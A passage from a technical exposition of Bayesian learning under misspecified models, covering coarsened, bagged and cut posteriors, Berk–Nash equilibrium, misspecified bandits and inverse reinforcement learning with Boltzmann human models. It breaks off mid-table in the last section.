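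*Predictive variational inference* (Lai and Yao, 2024) also scores the mixture, but it searches only among distributions with a convenient form and penalizes distance from both the ordinary posterior and the prior. McLatchie and colleagues object that the result is a compromise between prediction and parameter inference, with an error that more data cannot remove. In 2025, Shen and colleagues applied the idea with MMD to deterministic simulators, where an ordinary posterior that concentrates on one setting predicts a single outcome with no uncertainty. Computation has been the main obstacle. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation whose density can be computed at any point, as standard sampling methods require, and reports that its error decays rapidly.

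### What a new loss cannot supply

A new loss can change which hypothesis the posterior settles on, but not which hypotheses are available. For the alternating coin, the best hypothesis is still 0.5 under any proper score. Scoring the mixture doesn't help, because a mixture of chances of heads is another chance of heads. In the disaster example, a loss based on payoffs can move the posterior from hypothesis A to hypothesis B only because B is one of the available hypotheses.

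Updating on a loss also requires someone to know the loss. As with the earlier choice between rainfall and instrument faults, the readings can't determine whether the values near 20 should count, and Bissiri and colleagues take the loss as given. The problem is harder for an agent learning what a person wants, because how bad a mistake about those wants would be depends on the wants themselves.

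## Coarsened posteriors, bagged posteriors and cut models

An analyst can also keep the hypotheses and the log score but change how the data enter the calculation. *Coarsening* treats the observations as accurate only up to some error. *Bagging* averages the posteriors from many resampled datasets. A *cut model* prevents data the analyst distrusts from changing an estimate that better data can supply.

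### Coarsening: data that are only nearly right

Ordinary Bayesian updating conditions on the exact observations. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose instead that some hypothesis in the model generated clean data, and that recording errors or small effects missing from the model turned these into the observed data. The analyst never sees the clean data but believes that their distribution is close to that of the observed data. The *coarsened posterior* conditions only on the two distributions being close.

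Take $n$ tosses of a coin, and let $\hat x$ be the observed share of heads and $\hat X$ the share in the clean data. Coarsening conditions on the event that the KL divergence $D(\hat x\,\|\,\hat X)$ is below some limit $R$. Since the analyst usually has only a rough idea of the limit, $R$ gets an exponential prior with mean $1/a$. The probability that $R$ exceeds a value $d$ is then $e^{-ad}$, so the likelihood of a hypothesis $h$ becomes

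$$E_h\!\left[e^{-a\,D(\hat x\,\|\,\hat X)}\right],$$

where $E_h$ averages over the clean data that $h$ could have produced. Miller and Dunson approximate this average with bell curves. Let $\theta$ be the chance of heads under $h$.

1. The clean share $\hat X$ scatters around $\theta$ with variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$.
2. For shares close to each other, the divergence is about $(\hat x-\hat X)^2/(2\theta(1-\theta))$, so $e^{-aD}$ is a bell curve with variance $\theta(1-\theta)/a$.
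3. Averaging one bell curve over another adds their variances, which gives $\theta(1-\theta)\left(\frac1n+\frac1a\right)$.

An ordinary record of $m$ tosses would have variance $\theta(1-\theta)/m$. The coarsened data therefore count as $m=an/(a+n)$ tosses, and the analyst gets the same result by raising the likelihood to the power

$$w=\frac{a}{a+n}.$$

$m$ stays below $a$ however large $n$ becomes. The derivation applies to data with finitely many possible values, and Miller and Dunson describe its extension to continuous data as heuristic.

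When exactly half the tosses of a fair coin are heads, the odds in favour of a heads probability of 0.4 over one of 0.7 are as follows.

| Tosses | Ordinary odds | Tosses counted with $a=50$ | Coarsened odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 25 | 5 to 1 |
| 100 | 800 to 1 | 33 | 9 to 1 |
| 1,000 | $10^{29}$ to 1 | 48 | 24 to 1 |
| 10,000 | $10^{290}$ to 1 | 49.8 | 28 to 1 |

Jewson lists coarsened posteriors among the tempered ones, but a fixed learning rate only delays concentration, while the coarsened posterior's rate falls towards zero as data accumulate and prevents it. If the model allows every probability of heads and the prior is flat, the posterior standard deviation levels off near 0.07 for $a=50$. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate because corrupted data leave some uncertainty about the truth, however large the sample. With tied hypotheses of 0.25 and 0.75, 53 heads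 in 100 tosses give coarsened odds of 9 to 1 instead of the ordinary 729 to 1, and the coarsened odds return to even as more tosses bring the share of heads closer to one half.

The power depends on the total number of observations, so an analyst who receives data in batches has to recompute the posterior from all the data. If 10,000 tosses arrived in ten batches of 1,000 and the analyst used each coarsened posterior as the prior for the next batch, the tosses would count as 476 instead of 50.

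### Choosing how much to coarsen

The mean of $R$ is $1/a$, so the analyst can choose $a$ according to how large an error they expect. Near a fair coin, an error that shifts the share of heads by $\varepsilon$ produces a divergence of about $2\varepsilon^2$, which suggests setting $a=1/(2\varepsilon^2)$. Setting $a=50$ allows for a shift of ten percentage points, and $a=1{,}250$ allows for a shift of two.

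Miller and Dunson use the second value to compare the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair with the alternative that its chance of heads could be anything between 0 and 1. If 51% of 100,000 tosses are heads, the ordinary posterior odds are about 2 million to 1 against a fair coin, but the coarsened posterior still gives a fair coin a probability of 96%. If 56% are heads, well outside the tolerance, that probability drops to 0.4%.

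In a regression with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, if the model's error moves the predictions by about $\delta$, a reasonable choice of $a$ is $2\sigma^2/\delta^2$. Miller and Dunson applied this to the birthweights of 2,379 infants, with 71 possible predictors. The ordinary posterior gave nonzero weights to around ten of them. With $a=100$, which allows for errors of about 45 grams, the model typically kept only the infant's body length. With $a=500$, which allows for errors of about 20 grams, it added the mother's weight and, less certainly, the length of the pregnancy. Miller and Dunson think errors of at least 10 grams are likely, so they doubt some of the variables that only the ordinary posterior includes.

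An analyst with no such estimate can compute the posterior for a range of values of $a$ and look for a turning point beyond which raising $a$ hardly improves the fit. The exact value does not always matter. In one of Miller and Dunson's simulated time series with 10,000 observations, each observation depended on the previous four, plus a small disturbance that the model left out. The coarsened posterior put most of its probability on four for any $a$ between about 100 and 1,200. An analyst can also use simulations to choose $a$. *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations*, which models how the frequencies of genetically tagged lineages change, uses $a=500$, the largest value that still had a modest effect in simulations.

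### Evidence for coarsening and its price

Coarsening has been most useful for counting the groups in a population. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that modelling the population as a mixture of bell curves gives an unreliable count when the real groups are not exactly bell-shaped, even if the prior sets an upper limit on the number of groups. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two skewed groups. As the sample grew to 10,000, the ordinary posterior used more and more bell curves to reproduce the skew. With $a=100$, the coarsened posterior strongly favoured two at every large sample size, but it fit the shape of the data less well.

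Miller and Dunson also simulated data from a slightly curved relation and fitted a linear model to them. With 10,000 observations, three of the six ordinary 95% intervals for the coefficients missed the true values, while all six coarsened intervals contained them. One coarsened interval was much wider than necessary, and they call this excess width the main disadvantage of the method. They used their knowledge of the true curve to choose $a$. They leave open how to estimate $a$ from the data and offer no guarantee about coverage.

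In *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, Xue, Miller and colleagues (2026) choose the power by simulation instead of using the formula. They look for mutational signatures, the characteristic patterns of DNA changes that smoking, ultraviolet light and other causes leave in tumours. They simulate data from the model and from three altered versions of it, including one in which 2% of the mutations are contamination. They then take the largest power that recovers the known signatures in all of these data sets without producing false ones.

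On data simulated so that the model was wrong, this method found more of the true signatures than three existing methods did. It reported a false signature in only one of 15 simulated data sets. These tests somewhat favour the method, because Xue and colleagues chose the power using data from the same kinds of process. On real tumours, it found more signatures than the leading method in four of six cancers, with similar accuracy. The method did worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct.

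A single value of $a$ also has to suit every part of the model. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups of equal size. Coarsening worked when both were equally skewed, but when one was much more skewed, it split the more skewed group. Their own method measures the misfit of each group separately. On six sets of blood-cell measurements, the two methods agreed equally well with experts' groupings, but coarsening took 30 hours and their method took 2 hours. A simple non-Bayesian rule, which stops adding groups when the spread within them no longer falls much, did better than both.

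Like other forms of tempering, coarsening by KL divergence widens the posterior without changing its target. In the sensor example with five stray readings near 20, $a=100$ gives a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.28, still centred on 1. Miller and Dunson's definition also allows distances that are less sensitive to outliers, but the simple learning-rate formula does not apply to them.

### Bagging: averaging over resampled data

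The statistician Peter Bühlmann proposed applying bagging, a method for stabilizing predictions, to Bayesian posteriors. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, developed the large-sample theory. The method, called BayesBag, has four steps:

1. Draw $M$ observations at random from the real data, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Usually $M$ equals the number of observations, $n$.
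2. Compute the ordinary posterior from this resampled data set.
3. Repeat many times, for example 100.
4. Average the posteriors.

With the tied hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75 and a record of 53 heads in 100 tosses, the ordinary posterior for 0.75 is 0.9986. The number of heads in resampled records has a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 5, so it quite often falls below 50, and the posterior then strongly favours 0.25. Averaged over all resampled records, the posterior for 0.75 is about 0.72.

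If the coin is fair, the bagged posterior gives one of the two hypotheses a probability above 0.99 in only about 2% of samples of 100 tosses, compared with 62% for the ordinary posterior. With more data, the coarsened posterior returns to one half, while the bagged posterior becomes equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.72 is unremarkable.

When one hypothesis is closer to the truth, its bagged posterior probability roughly indicates how often it would win in new samples. For example, if two hypotheses put a coin's chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.7, a record of 50 heads in 100 tosses gives 0.4 a bagged probability of about 85%, and 0.4 wins in about 86% of 100-toss samples from a fair coin. The bagged probability of the closer hypothesis still approaches one as the number of tosses grows.

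### The width of a bagged posterior

The spread of a bagged posterior has two sources: the width of each ordinary posterior and the variation of their centres between resampled data sets. In the earlier notation, $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence and $K$ is the average squared score. With one parameter, Huggins and Miller's large-sample variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac1V+\frac{K}{V^2}\right).$$

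With $M=n$, this is the ordinary posterior variance plus the sandwich variance, which is the actual variance of the estimate. The interval is therefore never too narrow in large samples, but wider than necessary. Setting $M=n(1+V/K)$ gives the right width but requires estimates of $V$ and $K$. The results for the normal model with assumed standard deviation 1 are as follows.

| True standard deviation | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of bagged interval, $M=n$ | $M$ that gives 95% |
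|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 99.999% | $5n$ |
| 1 | 95% | 99.4% | $2n$ |
| 3 | 49% | 96% | $1.11n$ |
| 10 | 16% | 95% | $1.01n$ |

Bagged intervals thus have nearly the right width when the ordinary posterior is badly overconfident, and are most excessively wide when the model is correct or the ordinary intervals are already too wide. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) proves the same pattern for martingale posteriors, in which the analyst simulates future observations from a forecasting rule instead of starting from a prior. The bagged intervals reach at least the stated coverage in large samples, and bagging doubles the posterior variance when the forecasting rule is correct.

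The extra width makes separate studies agree more often. Suppose two analysts each collect 100 observations from the distribution with standard deviation 3. Their ordinary 95% intervals fail to overlap in about 36% of cases, so each analyst would often reject the other's result. Their bagged intervals fail to overlap in fewer than 1% of cases.

Comparing the two variances is also a way to check the model. They differ by a factor of two in large samples when the model is correct, and by a factor of ten in this example. Huggins and Miller propose an index, based on the bagged posterior, that measures mismatch between model and data. They test their theory and methods on simulated and real data, using linear regression, logistic regression and a hierarchical model.

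Bagging requires no new algorithm, but 100 resampled data sets require computing 100 posteriors, which is slow when each takes hours. *Variational bagging* (2025) combines bagging with faster approximations to the posterior. Resampling must also preserve any dependence between the observations. In the earlier example where a clerical error entered every reading nine times, resampling the entries one by one would raise coverage only from 49% to about 64%, while resampling each reading together with its copies would raise it to 96%. Like coarsening, bagging leaves the posterior centred on the KL-closest value.

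BayesBag is easy to confuse with Bayesian bagging, an older method that applies Bayesian resampling weights to a single best-fitting prediction rule. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) explains that BayesBag instead uses bagging to do Bayesian inference.

### Cut models: keeping distrusted data out of an estimate

Coarsening and bagging treat all the data alike, but analysts often trust one part of a model more than another. *Generalized Geographically Weighted Regression Model within a Modularized Bayesian Framework* recommends a learning rate when every part of the model may be wrong, and distinguishes this case from one where only a few components, or *modules*, are wrong.

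Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity $q$, with noise of standard deviation 1. The first gives 100 readings $Z$, which average 0. The second gives 1,000 readings $Y$, which average 1 but include an unknown constant bias $b$. The analyst puts a flat prior on $q$ and a prior on $b$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.

As an estimate of $q$, the first average has a variance of 0.01. The second has a variance of 0.011, made up of 0.001 from the noise and 0.01 from the unknown bias. Ordinary Bayes weights the two averages by the inverse of these variances and estimates $q$ as 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.62, which excludes the true value if the bias is 1 and $q$ is 0. The full posterior is also narrower than the posterior from the first instrument alone, so its width doesn't reveal the error.

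The cut model estimates $q$ in one direction only:

1. Draw a value of $q$ from its posterior given $Z$ alone.
2. Draw $b$ from its posterior given that value of $q$ and the readings $Y$.
3. Repeat, and collect the pairs.

This puts $q$ at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and $b$ at 0.91, also with a standard deviation of about 0.10. To see what changed, write the full posterior as a product:

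$$P(q,b\mid Z,Y)\;\propto\;P(q\mid Z)\;P(Y\mid q)\;P(b\mid q,Y).$$

The cut model drops the middle factor, through which the second instrument's readings influence the estimate of $q$. Statisticians call this influence *feedback*. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) describes cutting as a form of multiple imputation, in which an analyst fills in an unknown value several times and analyses the data with each value. According to the literature it cites, a cut can stop feedback from a suspect part of the model, reduce estimation error, and allow a second analyst to estimate $b$ without access to $Z$. Martyn Plummer also found in 2015 that a cut can help the sampling algorithms that compute posteriors move between values faster.

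### What a cut loses, and when to make one

If the prior on the bias is right, the second instrument provides as much information as about 91 extra readings from the first, and the cut model discards that information. In this example, the cut estimate has a larger average squared error than the full posterior mean whenever the true bias is below about 0.18, which is nearly two prior standard deviations.

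The analyst can check whether the two parts agree. Under the model, the two averages should differ by about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.145. The observed difference of 1 is almost seven standard deviations, so the prior on the bias is very probably wrong, unless the first instrument is biased too. One repair is to widen that prior to a standard deviation of 1. The full posterior then puts $q$ at 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.10, almost the same as the cut. In a large model, the analyst may know that a module is unreliable but not how to repair it, and a cut is then more practical.

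*Better together?* (2017) instead compares predictions to decide which data should inform which estimate. In its epidemiological example, the second data set did not help to predict the first, so the procedure estimates the first module's parameters from the first data set alone. It then selects the cut distribution for all the parameters together, because that is the only candidate that preserves this estimate. However, the cut distribution predicted the second data set worse than the full posterior did, and both predicted it worse than the second module on its own. In the two-instrument example, if $q$ is 0, the full posterior's log score on new readings from the first instrument is worse than the cut's by about 0.11 per reading. A hundred new readings would usually make the difference clear.

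*Semi-Modular Inference* raises the likelihood of the suspect data to a power between 0 and 1 when estimating the trusted quantity, and uses that likelihood in full when estimating the other quantities. A power of 0 gives the cut model and a power of 1 gives ordinary Bayes.

| Power on the second instrument's readings | Estimate of $q$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.096 |
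| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.082 |
| 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 0.48 | 0.072 |

A power of 0.1 removes less than a third of the shift in the estimate. The second instrument's readings still count as 100 readings, and the power does not change the false prior on the bias, which still makes them look informative about $q$. An analyst can choose the power by comparing predictions for held-out readings, but only if some of the data are trustworthy enough to test the predictions against. If the first instrument were biased, both the cut model and the comparison would rely on biased readings, and the cut model would attribute the whole error to the second instrument.

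## Learning from data that the agent's own actions produce

The concentration theorems assume that the data come from the same source whatever the learner does. A shop that sets its own prices breaks this assumption, because it sees only the demand at the prices it charges. The KL-closest hypothesis can then depend on the agent's actions, which in turn depend on its beliefs.

### A price that never settles

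In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko showed that a monopolist who learns about demand with a misspecified model can keep switching prices forever. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a numerical example. A monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The low price therefore earns 68 on average and the high price 20. The monopolist assumes that average sales are $a-bx$ at price $x$, and its prior covers values of $a$ from 33 to 40 and of $b$ from 3 to 3.5. The true values are $a=42$ and $b=4$, both outside these ranges.

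Suppose the monopolist always charges 10. The closest hypotheses are those that predict sales of 2 at that price, such as $a=37$ and $b=3.5$. Under that hypothesis, a price of 2 would sell 30 units and earn 60, so the monopolist has a reason to switch. If it always charges 2, the closest hypothesis is $a=40$ and $b=3$, which correctly predicts sales of 34 at that price but also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would earn 100. So the monopolist switches back.

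Over many periods, the posterior stays near the hypothesis with the smallest average divergence, with each price weighted by how often the monopolist has charged it. The high price looks better only while the monopolist has charged it in fewer than 1/36 of past periods. When the monopolist tries it, sales are far below the prediction and the estimate of $b$ rises. In each later period at the low price, sales are slightly above the prediction, which slowly lowers the estimate until the high price looks better again. The monopolist keeps returning to the high price of 10 indefinitely, charging it in about one period in 36.

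### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo call a stable combination of behaviour and belief a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. Their definition covers games with several players. Each player sees a private signal $s$, chooses an action $x$, and then observes a consequence $y$. A strategy $\sigma$ gives the probability $\sigma(x\mid s)$ of each action after each signal. Let $r(s)$ be the probability of the signal, $p_\sigma(y\mid s,x)$ the true probability of the consequence given everyone's strategies, and $h(y\mid s,x)$ its probability under hypothesis $h$. The divergence that matters to the player is

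$$K(\sigma,h)=\sum_{s,x} r(s)\,\sigma(x\mid s)\;D\big(p_\sigma(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\|\,h(\cdot\mid s,x)\big).$$

The strategies form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if, for every player, there is a belief $\mu$ over that player's hypotheses such that:

1. after each signal, every action that the player takes with positive probability has the highest expected payoff under $\mu$;
2. $\mu$ gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimize $K(\sigma,h)$.

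In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and believes that $a=40$ and $b=10/3$. Under that belief both prices earn 66.7, so the monopolist is indifferent between them.

Two older concepts also require each player's strategy to be optimal given the player's beliefs, but they restrict those beliefs differently.

| Concept | Requirement on beliefs |
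|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Correct about the consequences of every action |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Correct about the actions the player takes, possibly wrong about others |
| Berk–Nash equilibrium | As close as the model allows for the actions the player takes, possibly wrong about all actions |

The monopolist expects average sales of 33.3 and 6.7 at the two prices, but the true averages are 34 and 2. Because the monopolist charges both prices and is still wrong about them, the outcome is neither a Nash nor a self-confirming equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a player's model contains the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. If, in addition, all the closest hypotheses make the same predictions about every action, including those that nobody takes, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

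They also prove that every game with finitely many actions, signals and consequences has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, provided the model doesn't firmly rule out events that can happen. If the players' behaviour settles, it settles on such an equilibrium. The proof of this second result assumes that each action's payoff includes a small random term and that players maximize only their current payoff.

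A false model can still lead to the best action in equilibrium. Suppose a worker's income equals effort $x$ plus noise, effort costs $x^2/2$, and the tax on income $z$ is $0.1z^2$. The average tax rate is then $0.1z$, but the rate on an extra unit of income is $0.2z$, and the best effort is 0.83. Consider two workers with different false models of the tax. One assumes a single tax rate for all income, learns the average rate, and works too hard, with an effort of 0.91. The other assumes that the tax is a fixed amount plus a constant rate on income, and estimates both from data. This worker learns the right rate on extra income and chooses 0.83.

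### When behaviour settles

The definition of equilibrium doesn't say whether an agent will reach one. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study this for a single agent by following the share of past periods in which it took each action. They call these shares the *action frequency*. If $\sigma_t$ is the action frequency after $t$ periods, then

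$$\sigma_{t+1}=\sigma_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\big(\mathbf 1_{x_{t+1}}-\sigma_t\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1_{x_{t+1}}$ puts all its weight on the newest action. They prove that the posterior concentrates on hypotheses whose divergence, weighted by $\sigma_t$, is close to the minimum. This holds even if the frequency never settles. The next action therefore depends, up to a shrinking error, only on the frequency of past actions, and the long-run behaviour approximately follows a differential equation. (It is a generalized equation, because the agent may be indifferent between actions.)

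If the action frequency converges, its limit is an equilibrium in a slightly broader sense than above, because actions may be optimal under different beliefs, as long as each belief is confined to the closest hypotheses. If one equilibrium attracts the frequency from every starting point, the frequency is certain to converge. For example, the monopolist charges the high price whenever that price's share is below 1/36 and the low price whenever it is above, which moves the share back toward 1/36. The frequency therefore converges although the price doesn't. If several equilibria attract the frequency, it may end at any of them, and Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which it never converges.

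### Overconfidence that makes learning harmful

Even when beliefs do converge, learning can leave an agent worse off. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent who overrates its own ability and learns about something else, such as the ability of its teammates. Suppose average output is

$$a+b-(e-b)^2,$$

where $a$ is the agent's ability, $b$ is the teammates' ability and $e$ is the agent's action, such as how much work it delegates. The best action is $e=b$. The agent is certain that its ability is $a+0.2$, and its prior on $b$ covers only values within 0.5 of the truth. It sees output, but not the separate terms.

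Suppose first that the agent keeps $e$ at its best value. Output averages $a+b$, which is less than the agent expects, and it can only explain the shortfall by lowering its estimate of $b$. If the estimate is too low by $d$, the agent expects

$$(a+0.2)+(b-d)-d^2.$$

This equals the true average when $d^2+d=0.2$, so the estimate ends 0.17 too low.

If the agent instead sets $e$ to its own estimate of $b$, average output drops to $a+b-d^2$, while the agent expects $(a+0.2)+(b-d)$. The two agree when $d-d^2=0.2$, so the estimate ends 0.28 too low. (The equation's other solution, 0.72, lies outside the prior.)

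The extra error comes from the agent misreading the effects of its own bad actions. Suppose it keeps $e$ fixed for a long stretch, learns $b$ from that stretch alone, and then resets $e$ to the new estimate. If it starts with the best action, its estimate is too low by 0.17 after the first stretch, then by 0.23, 0.25 and 0.26 after the next three. Each reset lowers output, and the agent blames its teammates for the drop. An agent that started with the right belief about $b$ would have done better not to learn, because by the end learning lowers its output by 0.076 per period.

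Heidhues and colleagues also prove that the error grows when mistakes reduce output more. If the loss from a wrong action is halved to $\tfrac12(e-b)^2$, the estimate ends 0.23 too low instead of 0.28, because the agent has less lost output to explain. For an agent that underrates itself, choosing its own action reduces the error. If it underrates $a$ by 0.2, its estimate of $b$ ends 0.28 too high when $e$ stays at its best value, but only 0.17 too high when the agent sets $e$ itself, because its own mistakes lower output and bring the estimate back down.

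The overconfident agent's belief provably converges with probability one, under regularity conditions that include a unique stable belief. The proof tracks the highest and lowest values of $b$ that the agent never rules out. These bounds limit the actions it can take in the long run, which rules out more values, until only one is left. At that value, average output is exactly what the agent expects. The noise it infers from the data also matches the true noise distribution, so comparing the two cannot reveal the mistake.

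The harm disappears if output depends only on some combination of the two abilities, such as their sum. The agent then underestimates its teammates by exactly as much as it overrates itself, so it gets the sum right and acts optimally. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory test of the theory in which biased participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs. Letting them experiment to gather more information did not help and sometimes made things worse.

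### Bandits with a wrong reward model

A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms, in which the agent sees a reward only for the arm it picks. The total regret is the reward it loses over all rounds compared with always picking the best arm. When there are many arms, algorithms often use a model to estimate an arm's reward from its known features, so that trying one arm gives information about the others.

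Suppose an agent chooses between two arms and models their rewards as $3\theta$ and $\theta$ for some unknown $\theta$. The true rewards are 18 and 20. Ignoring noise, trials of the first arm give an estimate of $\theta=6$ and trials of the second give $\theta=20$. Any mixture of trials gives an estimate in between, which still ranks the first arm higher. An agent that trusts the model therefore picks the first arm every time and earns 2 less per round than it could, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

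Worst-case results generalize this. If the true rewards can differ from a linear model by up to $\rho$ per arm, then in some cases the regret of LinUCB, a standard algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible reward, grows at least in proportion to $\rho$ times the number of rounds. Other worst-case results show linear regret for any algorithm. In the two-arm example, an agent could ignore the model and try both arms, but that is impractical when there are many arms.

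If the true rewards are instead 20 and 18, the estimates of $\theta$ lie between 6.7 and 18, and the model again ranks the first arm higher, this time correctly. Its reward estimates can still be very wrong. The model may put the first arm's reward as high as 54, and every value of $\theta$ gets at least one reward wrong by 8.5 or more, although the true rewards differ by only 2.

In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2026) generalize this to a condition under which standard algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than time, however large the model's error. They give the full argument in a 2024 version of the paper, where they require the truly best arm to have the highest estimated reward however the agent divides its trials among the arms. For a linear model with $d$ parameters, one can check this by fitting the model exactly to each set of $d$ arms whose features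 are linearly independent. If all these fits rank the best arm first, so does every least-squares estimate, because each estimate is a weighted average of the exact fits.

With noisy rewards, the condition must hold with a margin. Regret then grows at most like the square root of the number of rounds, both for LinUCB and for an algorithm that picks a random arm with probability $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$ and the arm with the highest estimate otherwise. Over 10,000 rounds, the second algorithm's total regret is about 200 when the rewards are 20 and 18, but about 19,800 when they are 18 and 20. The agent cannot tell from the model alone which case it faces, because the condition depends on the true rewards.

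### Three kinds of long-run behaviour

*Thompson sampling* is a common way for a Bayesian agent to keep exploring. In each round, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what happens when neither of two hypotheses is true and each favours a different action. The outcome depends on which hypothesis is closer to the truth, as measured by KL divergence, under each action.

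Suppose a firm with no costs can charge 4 or 6, and its sales have normal noise with standard deviation 1. Under one hypothesis, average sales are 8 at price 4 and 6 at price 6, so 6 is the better price. Under the other, average sales are 4 at price 4 and 2 at price 6, so 4 is better.

| True average sales at prices 4 and 6 | Average revenue at prices 4 and 6 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 and 4.5 | 22 and 27 | Settles on one price, and chance decides which |
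| 7 and 5 | 28 and 30 | Settles on 6 |
| 7 and 3 | 28 and 18 | Switches forever |

In the first row, sales at each price favour the hypothesis under which that price is best. Dai and colleagues call this the *self-confirming* regime. With equal priors, the firm is equally likely to end up at either price, and if it settles on 4 it loses 5 per period. Despite the similar name, the final belief and price are not a self-confirming equilibrium, because the belief is wrong even about sales at the price the firm charges. A firm that settles on 6 expects to sell 6 units but sells 4.5. They do form a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

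In the second row, the same hypothesis fits better at both prices, a condition called *uniform dominance*, so the posterior always converges to it. The firm ends up at the better price here, but uniform dominance doesn't guarantee that. If sales at price 6 averaged 4.5 instead of 5, the firm would still settle on 6, although 4 would earn more.

In the third row, sales at each price favour the hypothesis under which the other price is best. In this *self-defeating* regime, the posterior keeps moving and never concentrates, however much data the firm collects. The probability of finding the posterior in any given range does converge, though. In the long run, the firm charges each price half the time and loses 5 per period on average.

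Dai and colleagues show that when both hypotheses assume the same wrong effect of price on sales, a firm that overestimates how much customers respond to price eventually settles. A firm that underestimates the response may keep switching if the true level of demand lies in an intermediate range. For more than two hypotheses, they give only sufficient conditions for either outcome. The conditions for the posterior to keep moving among all the hypotheses become harder to meet as the number of hypotheses grows, at least when the errors are fairly symmetric, so with many hypotheses it should usually end on one or keep moving among a few.

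### Actions that change later situations

In a *Markov decision process*, unlike in a bandit problem, an action affects the next state as well as what the agent learns, as when spending today reduces tomorrow's savings. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) extend their equilibrium to this case in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*. The divergence weights each combination of state and action by how often it occurs in the long run, and the strategy must be optimal for an agent that keeps its belief fixed.

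In one of their examples, a worker doesn't realize that layoffs are more common when jobs are hard to find. The worker searches mostly in bad times, becomes too pessimistic about future offers, and accepts wages that are too low.

Esponda and Pouzo's proof that stable behaviour must be an equilibrium works for impatient agents. A patient agent also cares about how its actions will change its beliefs. In a repeated problem without states, the agent never expects to lose by learning more, but they show that with states the value of experimenting can be negative. An action that is best under a fixed belief may then not be best for an agent that knows it will update. They exclude this possibility by considering only situations in which the agent thinks it has nothing left to learn.

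The 2024 paper by Banerjee and Gopalan gives a condition for Markov decision processes too. The algorithm they study estimates the value of each action by working backwards from the final stage. Given enough data, it finds the best policy with high probability if, whenever the fitted model ranks the best actions first at one stage, it also does so at the stage before. But this result assumes that a fixed policy collects the data, so the algorithm's mistakes do not affect the data it receives.

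## Inferring a reward function when the true one is missing

A shop that sets its own prices can see what it earns, but an agent that acts for a person often can't see its payoff, because how good an outcome is depends on what the person wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer those wants, in the form of a reward function, from the person's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward function to pursue.

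For some uses, the inferred reward function does not have to be correct. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can accept any reward function that produces the same driving. But an agent that has to serve the driver in new situations, where it has no driving to copy, needs the driver's real preferences.

### The Boltzmann human model

The agent's assumed rule for how wants turn into choices is its *human model*. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*. If the person chooses from a set of options $C$, and $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward of option $c$ under candidate $\theta$, then

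$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}.$$

$\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks good options. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and at large $\beta$ the person almost always takes the best option. With two options worth 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 95% at $\beta=3$. When one choice affects later ones, the formula uses the total reward the person can expect from choosing $c$ and then acting optimally.

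When the agent updates on choices with this formula, the truth can be missing in four places:

- *The reward functions.* The person may care about something that no candidate includes.
- *The human model.* The person may have a bias, such as impatience, that the formula leaves out.
- *The options.* The person may not have had, or noticed, every option in $C$, or may have had others.
- *What the person knew.* The person may have expected different results from an option than the agent does.

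In all four cases, the agent tends to explain the behaviour with the wrong reward function, because the reward function is the only part of its model it can adjust.

### A person who values safety and an agent that scores speed

Suppose a person gives safety a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 1, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$. The agent's candidate reward functions score only speed, with an unknown weight. The agent watches the person choose between two options, one of which is faster by one unit. In 90% of these choices the faster option is less safe by one unit, and in the other 10% the two are equally safe.

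| Kind of choice | Value of the faster option to the person, relative to the slower | How often the person picks it | Prediction of the closest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster option is less safe (90%) | 1 − 3 = −2 | 12% | 18% |
| Both equally safe (10%) | +1 | 73% | 18% |

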